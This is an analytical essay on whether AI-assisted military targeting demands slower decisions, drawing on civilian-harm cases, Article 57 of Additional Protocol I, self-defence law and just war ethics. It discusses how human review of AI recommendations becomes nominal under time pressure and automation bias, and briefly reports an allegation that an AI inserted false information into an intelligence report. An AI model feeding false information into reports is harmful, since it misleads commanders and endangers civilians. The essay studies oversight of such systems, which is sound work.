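Witnesses at a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026 warned Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Minab target passed through several stages of human review, which supports the warning. This review history does not show that an AI system chose the school by itself, or that reviewers working from the same file without AI would have caught the mistake.

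Three Democratic senators asked for further investigations the same month. Their letter mentioned Minab and a military interdiction that commanders called off after AI had allegedly put false information into an intelligence report. According to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, the material the senators released does not independently establish either failure. The senators did not explain how someone caught the alleged error in the report in time.

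### Errors after hours of observation

On 21 February 2010, the crew of an American Predator drone, working from Nevada, watched three vehicles in the Afghan province of Uruzgan for more than three hours. The crew thought the passengers were insurgents moving to attack US special forces several miles away. American helicopters then fired on the convoy, killing only civilians, 15 or 16 by the American count and 23 according to village elders.

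Major General Timothy McHale, who investigated, criticized the Predator crew for "inaccurate and unprofessional" reporting. Video analysts in Florida had reported seeing children, but the crew played this down, and the commander on the ground did not get a clear account of the doubts. His belief that his troops faced a growing threat determined how quickly he acted. More hours of the same observation might have given the crew more material to misread, but a rule to hold fire until the convoy came close or did something hostile would probably have saved the passengers, because it would not have depended on the crew's interpretation.

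The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021 also followed long surveillance. American drones tracked a white Toyota for about eight hours, three days after a suicide bombing at the airport had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organization. Analysts mistook his stops and the containers he loaded for signs of another bomb, and the strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

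Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force inspector general, blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. He found no violation of the law of war. He noted that a child was visible on the video about two minutes before the launch, but that a viewer could easily have missed the child. He recommended assigning someone in the room to challenge the team's assumptions.

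Said's finding is compatible with Stewart and Hinds's view that the Americans had too little time to learn the local pattern of life. Even eight hours of watching one car may not be enough to discover that its movements are ordinary. Fear of another bombing also constrained the Americans, at least as they saw the situation.

The drift-diffusion model from the previous section shows why longer observation can fail. If people misread what they see, the evidence moves their running total towards the wrong answer. With a drift of −1 instead of 1 and the same noise, raising the threshold from 1 to 2, so that they gather more evidence before deciding, increases their chance of choosing wrongly from about 88% to about 98%. They need a different source of evidence, or a colleague who interprets the same evidence differently.

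Investigators could at least trace these mistakes afterwards. War on the Rocks notes that the Kabul review reconstructed what analysts had seen and assumed, and warns that nobody could do the same for a target nominated by an AI whose reasoning is impossible to follow. A force might then repeat its errors even if it later allowed more time for review.

### Restrictions on air strikes in Afghanistan

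The best evidence that restraint saves civilians comes from a policy change during the war in Afghanistan. In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the NATO-led International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), ordered his troops to limit air strikes on homes and other places where civilians were likely to be. Troops under fire from a house might have to withdraw instead of calling in an air strike, unless they needed the strike to protect themselves.

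The United Nations mission in Afghanistan counted civilian deaths each year and recorded who caused them. Its figures for pro-government forces include deaths caused by Afghan and international troops.

| Year | All civilian deaths | Caused by pro-government forces | Of these, from air strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 2,118 | 828 | 552 |
| 2009 | 2,412 | 596 | 359 |
| 2010 | 2,777 | 440 | 171 |

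Civilian deaths from air strikes fell by 69% between 2008 and 2010, while the number of foreign troops rose sharply. Other civilian deaths caused by pro-government forces hardly changed, going from 276 to 269. Almost all of the improvement therefore came in the kind of attack that McChrystal had restricted most heavily. The other deaths serve as a rough control group, and the comparison makes it more likely that his policy was responsible.

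This still does not prove that McChrystal's order caused the fall. ISAF had already tightened its rules in 2008, so the fall may have begun before his order, and insurgents may have changed where they fought. The restrictions also did not prevent the Uruzgan strike seven months after he issued them. Total civilian deaths kept rising because the Taliban and other insurgents killed more people.

Some soldiers complained that the rules put them in greater danger. Coalition deaths rose from about 300 in 2008 to about 700 in 2010, but thousands more troops were fighting in dangerous areas and roadside bombs caused many of the deaths, so the totals do not measure the effect of the rules.

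McChrystal's order also did not set a minimum waiting time. It made troops consider other options, and often they did not strike. The figures are therefore good evidence for limiting certain attacks, but only indirect evidence for taking longer to decide on the remaining ones.

### Deaths per strike and deaths in total

The United States later loosened its rules in Afghanistan, and the number of strikes rose. Neta Crawford, in *Afghanistan's Rising Civilian Death Toll Due to Airstrikes* (2020), found that civilian deaths from international air strikes rose by about 330% between 2016 and 2019. Over the same years, the number of bombs and missiles American-led aircraft released rose from 1,337 to 7,423, according to the US Air Force. Deaths rose to about 4.3 times their earlier level and weapons released to about 5.6 times, so the average number of deaths per weapon fell by more than a fifth.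 The growth in bombing was large enough to account for the whole increase in deaths, even if individual strikes had become no more careless.

A similar calculation for Iran would be fragile, because one error more or less would change the average greatly. An early Iranian count, quoted by CNA, gave more than 1,200 civilian deaths. The mistaken strike at Minab killed more than 150 people, so it alone may have caused about an eighth of the total.

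Supporters of speed could argue that a faster campaign ends sooner and so kills fewer people overall. The Iran war offers little evidence for this so far. Nearly nine months after it began, O'Connor reported that Iran was still striking American forces in the region. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told him that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. But nobody can know how a slower campaign would have gone, and one inconclusive war does not rule out that speed shortens others.

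It would help most to compare similar strikes that had long and short reviews, with and without AI. Outsiders cannot make this comparison, and the US military may not be able to either. In February 2024 an American air strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior official said at the time that the strikes had used AI targeting, but according to CNA the military now says it has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in a particular strike. Until armed forces record the review time, the age of the intelligence and the use of AI for each target, researchers will have to infer the effect of speed from a few disasters and some yearly totals.

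## Whether existing international law already requires slower decisions

No treaty on armed conflict sets a minimum time for deciding to attack. Lawyers who think international law already requires slower decisions base their argument on duties that take time to carry out. Most of these are in Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that more than 170 states have ratified.

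### The duties in Article 57

Article 57 begins with a general duty to take constant care to spare civilians during military operations. According to *Principle of precautions*, a page from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, this duty applies throughout the planning and execution of an operation and requires more care when the risk to civilians is higher.

People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods to avoid or at least minimize civilian harm. This can include choosing when to strike, for example bombing a factory at night after the workers have gone home. They must not attack if they expect civilian losses to be excessive in relation to the military advantage.

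An attacker must cancel or suspend a strike, even after approving it, if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the losses would be excessive. The attacker must also give effective advance warning of an attack that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it, as when the attack depends on surprise.

Other articles of *Additional Protocol I* require an attacker who is in doubt to treat a person as a civilian, and to presume that a house, school or other normally civilian place is not in military use. An attacker who runs out of time before resolving such doubts must therefore hold fire. This presumption helps less when a database lists a school as part of a military compound, as at Minab, because staff may not realize there is any reason for doubt.

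The argument for slower decisions starts from these duties. An attacker must make every feasible check, and it is often feasible to look at a recent image or a second intelligence source. These checks take time, so a commander may not set a pace that rules them out. If officers have recent images and need ten minutes to compare a target with them, an order to approve three targets a minute is an order to skip the comparison. The duty to cancel leads to a similar conclusion, because someone has to keep watching the target after approval and needs enough time to stop the attack.

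On this argument, the law requires attackers to make every feasible check, and decisions are slower only because checking takes time. An attack within seconds would therefore be lawful if the attacker could make all those checks that quickly, and an attack after a week's delay would still be unlawful if nobody had used the time to check anything.

### Whether a person must have time to check

Amoroso and colleagues argue that law and ethics already oblige armed forces to resist the desire for speed. In their view, existing rules require people to act as a fail-safe, catching errors that the software misses. Reviewers cannot do this if they have too little time, cannot understand how the software produces its suggestions and face pressure from superiors to approve them. A force that makes its reviewers keep pace with its software therefore has only nominal human control.

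Amoroso and colleagues concede that producing targets faster does not by itself break any rule. They object to Israel's reported practice in Gaza because of the very short reviews, the pressure to produce targets and an error rate of about 10%. They conclude that Israel failed to take the required precautions. They also argue that, by accepting that error rate, Israel accepted that it was virtually certain to strike people it may not lawfully attack.

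If the reports are accurate, the charge about precautions is strong, because reviewers could have examined the intelligence behind each name. The argument from virtual certainty is too broad, because it would also apply to a force that chose 1,000 targets with 99% accuracy. That force would be virtually certain to make at least one mistake (its chance of making none is about 1 in 23,000), yet the law does not forbid fighting with imperfect information.

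The thesis also assumes that a person has to do the checking. Some military lawyers think Article 57 requires an analysis that software might one day perform as well as a person. If they are right, an attacker could fulfil the duty at machine speed. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues instead that machines may carry out technical tasks but people must determine whether an attack is lawful.

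The treaty's wording favours the ICRC's position. Article 57 addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), a Lieber Institute essay by the legal researcher Anna Rosalie Greipl, cites this phrase as one of the few that clearly imply a human decision-maker. But the drafters wrote in the 1970s and had no reason to consider whether software might decide.

The ICRC says that people using a decision-support system "must" assess information from all reasonably available sources and must not base a legal assessment on the system's output alone. But it recommends only that armed forces "should consider" how to maintain tactical patience, perhaps by deliberately slowing down at certain points. It also accepts that careful use of AI can make analysis both quicker and more thorough, which could help a force obey the law.

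Zhou and Greipl, writing on the ICRC's blog, similarly propose that users should have "adequate time and space" to question a system's output. In her later essay, Greipl doubts that such safeguards will be enough. Her example is software that mistakes a disabled civilian's way of walking for a sign of danger. A reviewer who makes the same assumption could study the video for ten minutes and still agree with the software.

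### The case for leaving pace to commanders

The simplest reply is that the treaty's drafters could have set a minimum time for decisions but did not. Al Majalla's *Artificial intelligence is rewriting the rules of war and peace* points out that the law requires a commander to verify a target but does not always specify how much time the commander must have.

Article 57 also requires only what is feasible. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that "feasible" means practicable or practically possible, taking into account all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Several other NATO members made similar declarations. The US Defense Department's law-of-war manual uses much the same definition. It lists the time a precaution would take among the factors commanders may weigh, along with its effect on the mission, the risk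 to their own troops and the likely benefit to civilians. An officer can therefore argue that an hour's wait is not feasible if the enemy would use that hour to escape or attack.

Courts must also judge commanders on what they knew at the time. Dorsey describes the legal test for civilian harm as whether a trained and competent commander would have made the same decision in good faith under similar conditions. An early example is the case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general whose troops devastated the Norwegian province of Finnmark in the Second World War. An American military tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of wanton devastation because he had believed that military necessity required it, even though he may have been wrong.

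A committee reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia to advise the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) on whether to open investigations. It also left commanders considerable freedom, calling the duty to verify targets "high but not absolute". It said commanders must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence, but they and their aircrews need some discretion over how to use their resources. It added that if precautions work in a very high percentage of cases, a few failures do not necessarily make them inadequate.

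Finally, Lubin's *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* (2025) lists the United States, Israel, India and Iran among the states that have not ratified the Protocol, so the treaty did not bind any of the three main parties to the Iran war. But customary law binds even states that have not ratified a treaty, and Diakonia, a Swedish aid organization, notes that the ICRC's study of customary law includes the duty to take precautions as Rule 15. The American manual also accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. The main disagreement is therefore over how much precaution the duty requires.

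These replies show that the law does not set one minimum time for every attack, but they do not let a commander choose any pace at all. The British declaration refers to information from all sources "reasonably available" to a commander, and a file can be available even if the commander chooses not to open it. Discretion over how to check a target also does not permit a commander to skip the check.

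### The bridge at Grdelica

On 12 April 1999 an American aircraft launched a guided bomb at a railway bridge at Grdelica, in southern Serbia, and hit a passenger train crossing it. The crew then launched a second bomb at the bridge and hit the train again. Amnesty International's *"Collateral Damage" or Unlawful Killings?* (2000) reports 12 civilian deaths, while Human Rights Watch's *Civilian Deaths in the NATO Air Campaign* (2000) reports 20.

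NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, showed a video from the first bomb and said its operator had had less than a second to react, but the video was running too fast. An analyst quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2000), a partisan outlet, measured 2.3 seconds on the video between the train's clear appearance and the impact, which would mean the train was travelling at 300 kilometres an hour. If it was really travelling at 100, the video was running at three times normal speed and the operator had about 6.9 seconds. The analyst thought the train was probably slower still, which would have given the operator more time.

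The ICTY committee concluded that the bridge was a legitimate target and that the crew had not deliberately aimed at the train. It thought the operator probably had no more than seven or eight seconds to react, even by the critics' estimates. Its members disagreed about whether the second strike was reckless, but all advised against an investigation. Amnesty International concluded that the attack appeared to have violated Article 57 because the crew did not stop after hitting the train.

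Both conclusions could be right. The committee was considering criminal charges, which require intention or recklessness, but a state can break Article 57 through carelessness without anyone having committed a crime. The committee's advice is therefore weak evidence that the second strike was lawful.

The operator had only seconds while the first bomb was in flight, and no change in cockpit procedure could have given him more. According to Clark, the operator realized that he had hit a train before he aimed the second strike at the other end of the bridge. The crew could have waited at that point, since the bridge would still have been there the next day. Staying or returning might have exposed the aircraft to Serbian air defences, but the crew had to weigh that risk against the lives of the surviving passengers.

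### A building, a launcher and a missile

Grdelica suggests a middle position, in which the duty to verify forbids haste if an attacker has created its own shortage of time and would lose nothing militarily by waiting, but may not forbid it if the threat itself creates the shortage.

Who caused the shortage of time is relevant, but the military disadvantage of waiting matters more. An attacker may have a sound reason for setting a short timetable, such as hitting many air-defence sites before their crews can react. A check can be feasible even if it causes some military disadvantage, because feasibility includes humanitarian considerations. An attacker should therefore accept a small disadvantage to avoid a serious risk of killing many civilians.

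If a headquarters building has stood in the same place for years, an attacker would usually lose very little by spending another day checking it against recent images, so the law requires the check. A plan to hit many sites at once, as in the Iran war, does not rule out checking them beforehand. The law might not require the extra day if the real target is a person inside who might leave, as in the al-Mansur strike.

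The case is harder when a mobile missile launcher stops beside a block of flats and will probably fire at a city in ten minutes. A three-minute check of live video is feasible, but a 30-minute one is not. The attackers must still consider a smaller weapon and decide whether the expected deaths in the flats would be excessive. If they cannot tell a launcher from a civilian lorry, they may not guess just because time is short. States disagree about how much doubt rules out an attack. The United Kingdom has declared that the presumption of civilian status for people applies only if substantial doubt remains, and does not override a commander's duty to protect troops.

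A ship's crew may have 40 seconds to respond to an incoming missile. The Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against an adversary "whether in offence or in defence", so its rules on attacks can apply to defensive fire. But the crew has to do most of the checking in advance, for example by learning the civilian flight routes and deciding which radar signals justify firing. During the 40 seconds, crew members can do little more than look at the information already on their screens. A general duty to wait would therefore be unreasonable in this situation, but the law could reasonably require the crew to prepare.

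### Judging civilian harm in a hurry

After verifying a target, a commander must still judge whether the expected civilian losses would be excessive. The Protocol contains no formula for this judgement. Dorsey argues that it has to fit the particular attack, and that commanders need to reconsider it when circumstances change.

The fixed casualty limit that she warns about is called the non-combatant casualty cutoff value. Officers may be able to approve a strike without asking a higher authority if the estimate of civilian deaths is below the cutoff. But being below the cutoff does not make a strike lawful. With a cutoff of ten, an attack expected to kill eight civilians might be lawful if it destroyed a missile battery and unlawful if it killed only one guard. Officers in a hurry may assume that both attacks are lawful because the estimate is below ten.

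Dorsey also warns of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. If software first estimates three deaths, a commander may not move far enough from that figure when new information suggests 12. She adds that target lists can grow so long that staff skip verification. The estimate of civilian harm may then be for the wrong building or the wrong person.

A cutoff for expected civilian deaths can also slow decisions down. Strikes with estimates above it go to a more senior officer, so the attacks likely to kill the most civilians get more scrutiny. The legal danger is that officers may approve strikes below the cutoff without making the judgement the law requires.

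### Choices made before the war

The pace of a decision often depends on choices that engineers and officials made years earlier. Lubin, a law professor at Indiana University, illustrates this with an imaginary fleet of drones called Emberstrike. Its designers train it on data from rural battles, and its owners then send it to a city. There it flags civilians repairing rooftop antennas as suspicious and produces far more alerts than its operators can review. The rules require a human to approve each strike, but the overloaded operators approve too many.

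If Emberstrike's operators had to decide within seconds, they could fairly say that a proper review was not feasible. The designers and buyers had much more time and could have foreseen the problem. Lubin therefore wants international law to cover *jus ante bellum*, or just preparation for war, so that such design choices are examined before anyone uses the weapon.

He does not think current law does this adequately. Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to review whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. But lawyers disagree about whether customary law contains the same duty, and it is unclear whether "method of warfare" covers software that only gives advice. Few states have publicly acknowledged carrying out such reviews.

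The ICRC reads the duty more broadly, holding that states must review a decision-support system if it forms part of a weapon or of how they expect to use one, and that the review must take automation bias into account. On this reading, a reviewer could ask how many recommendations the system will produce and how many its users can properly check. For decision-support systems in general, however, the ICRC recommends reviews only as policy or good practice.

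Lubin also argues that the duty of constant care extends into peacetime and applies to gathering intelligence. He admits this interpretation is progressive, and other lawyers find the duty's precise meaning uncertain. International criminal law offers even less support for a peacetime duty, because a war crime must be connected to an armed conflict.

The duty to verify better supports a limited duty to prepare. To meet the ICTY committee's demand for an effective intelligence system, an attacker must start building one before the first target appears. This supports a duty to have working databases and enough trained staff, but it does not settle whether a state breaks the law as soon as it buys an unsuitable system. That question matters less for fixed targets, because officers can still stop and check during the war. It matters most in air defence, where they may have no time to make up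 for a bad design.

### Self-defence and the *Caroline* formula

The law on the resort to force applies instead when a government is deciding whether to go to war. Article 51 of the United Nations Charter preserves a state's right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Self-defence must be necessary and proportionate, and many lawyers say it must also meet a test of immediacy, meaning that the response must come reasonably soon, because a strike long after the danger has passed looks like punishment.

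The requirement that self-defence be immediate allows weeks of preparation in practice. Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands on 2 April 1982, and Britain made its main landing to retake them on 21 May. The United States began bombing Afghanistan 26 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Both governments claimed self-defence despite these delays.

In December 1837 a British force crossed the Niagara River from Canada and destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamer that had been supplying Canadian rebels. The US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, wrote in 1841 that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". This is the best-known formula about urgency, and lawyers now cite it mainly when they debate whether a state may strike before an attack has begun. Some states deny altogether that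 it may.

Webster was limiting the use of force, not advising governments to act without thinking. His formula lets a state strike only if it has no time to deliberate, but lacking time is not enough to justify a strike, just as a rule that only adults may vote does not give every adult a vote. If a warning leaves 25 minutes before a missile lands, and a second radar can confirm or refute the warning within eight, a government that fires after two minutes cannot claim that it had no moment for deliberation.

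The shortage of time must also come from the threat. Otherwise a state could satisfy the formula by connecting its sensors to its weapons so closely that nobody had time to object. Webster required the danger to leave no choice, so a state that removed its own choice in advance has not met that condition.

### Attacking on a false warning

A government might check a machine's warning and still mistakenly believe, in good faith, that it is under attack. Amoroso and colleagues call the use of force based on such a mistake "putative" self-defence. They note that legal scholars have written little about it, mostly in connection with cyberattacks.

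Supporters of this plea can argue that governments are never completely certain, and that the law of armed conflict already judges commanders on the information they had. A state that had to be certain might be destroyed while it waited. But Article 51 refers to an attack that occurs, not one that a government only believes is occurring, and the country attacked by mistake has done nothing wrong.

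The International Court of Justice has not settled the question. In a 2003 case about American attacks on Iranian oil platforms, it described the requirement of necessity as strict and objective, which counts against relying on sincere belief alone. But that case was not about a false alarm. Iran also sued the United States over the shooting down of Flight 655, but the two governments settled in 1996 before the court ruled.

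Even if the law accepts honest mistake as a defence, the mistake should at least have to be reasonable. A warning from an accurate system can still be weak evidence. Suppose a system gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000 and detects 99.9% of real attacks. If the chance of a real attack on a quiet day is one in ten million, only about one alarm in a thousand is genuine. In a crisis where the daily chance of attack is one in a thousand, a government would have much better reason to believe an alarm, but about one in 11 would still be false.

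The consequences of a mistake also affect how much checking is reasonable. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice found that using nuclear weapons would generally be contrary to the law of armed conflict, but it left open whether a state could use them in extreme self-defence, when its survival is at stake. Amoroso and colleagues therefore regard the extra time spent checking a nuclear warning as a legal safeguard as well as an ethical requirement. If no check can finish before the missile lands, the government must still consider whether it is necessary to fire before impact, which depends partly on whether its forces could survive the attack and respond afterwards.

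## The ethical case for a duty to wait and the case against it

A strike can be lawful and still be wrong because the attacker did not wait. People who think so usually argue that nobody should kill on weak evidence when they could get better evidence, that governments should use force only when nothing else will work, or that killing responsibly requires time to reflect. Opponents answer that delay also leads to deaths, and that people can do much of their reflecting before a battle starts.

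### How sure an attacker must be

Philosophers disagree about how much evidence a soldier needs before killing someone. Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, argues that soldiers may never intentionally kill a person they believe to be a civilian, or one they do not reasonably believe to be a combatant. Above this fixed minimum, Haque argues, the certainty they need depends partly on how bad it would be to kill a civilian by mistake compared with sparing a combatant.

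Ferzan (2019), in *Deontological Distinction in War*, would base the minimum on the evidence instead of the soldier's beliefs. She asks for a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the target is more likely than not to be a combatant. Lazar, in *In dubious battle*, considers the much stricter standard used in criminal trials, "beyond a reasonable doubt", and concludes that it does not work. In a talk with the same title, he favours decision theory, which weighs each possible outcome by its probability.

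A minimum standard of evidence does not by itself create a duty to wait. If a target is 60% likely to be a combatant, the evidence meets Ferzan's minimum, even though four in ten such strikes would hit a civilian. A duty to wait also depends on the premise that attackers must reduce the risk to civilians when they can do so without sacrificing too much.

Michael Walzer, whose book *Just and Unjust Wars* shaped the modern debate, is the usual source for this premise. *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War* (Lazar, 2010) credits him with several judgements, including that soldiers must minimize unintended harm to noncombatants. *Evaluating the Revisionist Critique of Just War Theory* (Lazar, 2017) explains that he also requires such harm to be proportionate to the military gain. The duty to minimize harm supports waiting more strongly than the proportionality requirement does, because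 a proportionate strike can still kill people whom another ten minutes of watching would have saved.

Elsewhere, Lazar argues that a killing is worse the more likely it was that the victim was not liable to attack, meaning that the victim had done nothing to lose the right not to be killed. On that view, killing an innocent person after a hasty check is worse than killing one after a careful check that failed to reveal the mistake.

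### What an hour's wait is worth

Suppose an air force faces 100 decisions in which it can strike a house now or watch it for another hour. It hits the wrong house ten times if it always strikes at once but only four times if it always waits, and each mistake kills five people. Waiting therefore saves 30 lives, or 0.3 per decision.

In the other 90 cases the house is the right one, but the person inside might leave during the hour. If 5% of these targets escape and each then kills four people, the delay leads to 18 deaths, or 0.18 per decision, so waiting is better. If 10% escape, it leads to 0.36 deaths per decision, and the air force should strike at once. Striking at once becomes the better choice when the escape rate rises above about 8.3%.

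| Choice | Expected lives saved by waiting | Expected lives lost by waiting | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait one hour, 5% escape | 0.30 | 0.18 | Wait |
| Wait one hour, 10% escape | 0.30 | 0.36 | Strike now |
| Wait one hour, 10% escape, but the air force finds half of them before they kill | 0.30 | 0.18 | Wait |
| Wait a second hour, another 5% escape, errors fall from 4% to 3% | 0.05 | 0.17 | Strike after the first hour |

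The last row shows that the same reasoning can support waiting one hour and oppose waiting a second hour. Similarly, each extra delay in the speed-accuracy model prevented fewer errors than the one before.

The calculation assumes that watching never leads staff to spare a real target by mistake. If it led to three such mistakes in the 90 cases, another 12 people would die, and waiting would no longer have an advantage at an escape rate of 5%.

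### Killing and failing to prevent a killing

The sum also counts a death the air force causes as no worse than one it fails to prevent. Haque thinks that killing is worse than letting someone die. A summary of Haque and Al-Hakim's seminar on *Killing in the Fog of War* (2012) adds that simple balancing leaves out the difference between killing civilians intentionally and unintentionally.

Giving even modestly more weight to deaths the air force causes than to deaths it fails to prevent can change which option is better. At an escape rate of 10%, the two options are equal if a death it causes counts 1.2 times as much. If it counts twice as much, waiting is better until the escape rate reaches about 17%. But nobody has shown what the right weight is. Ferzan objects to adding any extra weight once the evidence has passed the minimum, because she thinks this counts the same moral difference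 twice.

A simple count of lives can also support a strike on evidence that Haque and Ferzan would reject. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the house is the wrong one, with five innocent people inside, and a 40% chance that it holds someone who will otherwise kill 20. Striking would kill three innocent people on average and save eight. Ferzan's minimum forbids the strike because the house is probably the wrong one. It requires the air force to look for better evidence if there is time and to hold fire if there is not.

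Under such a duty to wait, more people would die on average. Its defenders can say that people in an ordinary house have a right not to be killed on a guess, even one that would save others. This is a reason to require a minimum level of evidence before a strike, as well as comparing the expected number of deaths.

### Last resort and the judgement it requires

Just war theory, the tradition of moral thought about when and how to fight, holds that a government may go to war only as a last resort. The government must have good reason to think that negotiation, sanctions and other peaceful means would fail. Finding out whether they would fail often takes time. In April 1982, while a British fleet sailed for the Falklands, the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, travelled between London and Buenos Aires in search of a settlement. The slow voyage left time to learn whether talks could work.

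The principle of last resort does not set a waiting period. A country under bombardment may run out of peaceful options within minutes, while another government could spend a year preparing an invasion without making a serious offer. The principle also cannot require trying everything conceivable, because a government could always hold one more meeting.

Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, asks what habits of mind leaders need to judge whether force is justified. He considers two related principles, that a war should have a reasonable prospect of success and that a limited strike should not be likely to escalate into open war. Applying either principle requires a forecast, so AI might seem well suited to the task. Renic accepts that people forecast wars badly. In 2022, Russian and Western experts widely expected Russia to overwhelm Ukraine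 quickly. Software would also lack the anger and desire for revenge that have started many wars.

But someone still has to decide what would count as success. For Ukraine, it could mean surviving as an independent state, recovering the land lost since 2022 or retaking Crimea as well. Renic thinks good software would surely have predicted NATO's quick military victory in Libya in 2011. Yet the country then collapsed politically. He fears that leaders who receive a confident forecast will stop asking what kind of peace they want.

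He also warns of action bias, an irrational preference for doing something over doing nothing, as when goalkeepers facing a penalty dive instead of standing still. He proposes keeping some "slack" in the process so that leaders can weigh political, legal and moral considerations and adapt to surprises.

Renic does not test whether AI makes leaders more eager to act, and one of his examples, the Vietnam War, suggests that more time does not by itself lead to wiser decisions. The United States spent years there measuring progress by counting enemy dead. Extra time gives advisers a chance to ask what victory would look like and what the government could offer instead of fighting, but this helps only if leaders want to know the answers.

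*Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) describes how automated self-defence might start a war that no leader had decided on, for example through an automatic reply to a cyberattack. Nobody would be judging at that moment whether force was a last resort. Officials would have had to consider that earlier, when they chose which responses to automate.

### Hesitation and moral agency

In the arguments from evidence and last resort, time matters because it may lead to a better decision. Some writers think that reflection also matters in itself. In *On the new demise of ethics*, Schwarz argues that moral agents must be able to take responsibility towards other people, which requires the capacity and space to reflect on those people's position as well as their own. She calls AI's emphasis on speed "utterly incompatible with ethical deliberation".

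Schwarz would probably object to the calculation about the house as well. She criticizes philosophers who treat killing as a numerical puzzle, as in the trolley problem, where someone must choose whether to sacrifice one person to save five from a runaway trolley. She thinks this turns people into data and makes it easier to avoid responsibility for their deaths. That is a real danger if an officer treats the result as an instruction. But an officer who refuses to estimate the risks still has to choose between waiting and striking, and the people who may die if the target escapes matter too. An officer can make the estimate and still accept responsibility for the outcome.

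In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the 'Right for Machine Hesitation'*, Almeida, Mendonça and Filgueiras (2025) say a machine can run many checks but cannot pause for ethical reflection, and they propose a new human right to hesitation. They do not explain who would hold it. A right held by soldiers would protect those who refuse to be hurried, while one held by possible victims would require someone to hesitate before attacking them.

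In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler treats hesitation and guilt as signs that a commander takes responsibility seriously. He thinks a justified killing still leaves a moral burden, and he fears that software will help commanders stop feeling it.

But hesitation can also come from indecision or fear of blame, and people can act well without it, as when a driver brakes at once for a child in the road. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, notes that training can speed up some ethical responses, such as giving first aid to a wounded comrade during an attack, but that conscious deliberation cannot be sped up in the same way. So a responsible soldier needs to have reflected at some point, and to be able to stop when something looks wrong, but need not pause before every shot.

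### Three roles for people in control of weapons

Amoroso and colleagues give a more practical account of why people need time. In their view, people should act as a fail-safe, bear accountability and exercise moral agency. Each role has different time requirements.

A person acting as a fail-safe needs time and independent information before an attack, because finding a mistake afterwards can't save the people it killed. That person may need less time if better software or a second reviewer catches more errors.

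Accountability depends more on who had the power to change the outcome than on who signed the approval. It would be unfair to put all the blame on a reviewer who gets 20 seconds per target if a superior set the pace. Fear of blame can also discourage operators from overriding the software. Amoroso and colleagues point out that an operator who wrongly overrides it is likely to take the blame, whereas one who follows bad advice can blame the AI. Devitt uses the term "cooked apples" for capable soldiers whose place in a complex system leaves them with too little understanding or control to be responsible. More time may help them, but so would making the commander answer for the workload.

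When people decide to kill, they act as moral agents who recognize what they are doing. Machines cannot take over this role by becoming more accurate. It is less clear whether the role requires time just before the attack. A person who approves a strike on a particular house can think about the people inside, while someone who authorizes a weapon to attack any matching target next week can think only about kinds of people and situations. If someone must consider each possible victim individually, advance authorization is not enough. But that standard would also rule out many older weapons, such as landmines and artillery fired at an area.

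### Soldiers and civilians under attack

The most direct objection to waiting is that other people may die in the meantime. A commander has duties to the soldiers in the unit, who may be under fire, and to the civilians it is there to protect. Lazar argues in *Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War* that duties to protect the people we love help justify killing in war, and can even override the right to life of some people who are not liable to attack. Ferzan similarly thinks that the difference between killing and letting die matters little when soldiers owe special duties to one another.

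These duties can change the answer in the example of the house. Suppose the four people an escaped target would kill are the commander's own soldiers. At an escape rate of 5%, an immediate strike becomes better than waiting if each soldier's life counts more than about 1.7 times as much as the life of a person in the wrong house.

A duty to comrades probably does not go that far. A parent may spend money on their own child that would have saved two strangers, but may not kill a stranger to obtain an organ for the child. A special duty to protect someone does not automatically permit moving the danger onto other people. As McMahan notes in *Comment on “Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War”*, Lazar tries to explain how fighting can be permissible at all when it inevitably kills people who are not liable to be killed. Even if Lazar's explanation works, it does not follow that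 soldiers may skip a check that would put them in no greater danger.

Duties to civilians under attack are easier to defend, because they do not require the commander to value some innocent lives above others. If a launcher is about to fire at a city, the people there have as strong a claim to protection as those who live beside the launcher, and a long wait may leave them unprotected. This is a strong objection to requiring delay in every case, but it does not justify haste when the target is a fixed building or a person who poses no threat for the next day.

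### The claimed duty to use faster tools

Some supporters of military AI say ethics requires armed forces to adopt it. Computer Weekly's *Military AI caught in tension between speed and control* reports on a panel where Major General Rupert Jones said AI would help commanders make the best possible decisions in the least time. Henry Gates of the defence company Helsing argued that Britain should move fast to deter attacks and influence regulation. Keith Dear of Fujitsu made the strongest claim about individual decisions, saying that once a machine applies the law of war better than people do, it becomes "unethical not to delegate authority to the machine".

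Filler argues more cautiously that a commander who refuses AI that could reduce civilian harm or protect friendly forces may be accepting avoidable deaths in order to feel morally safe. Keeping to a slow human process is therefore not automatically blameless.

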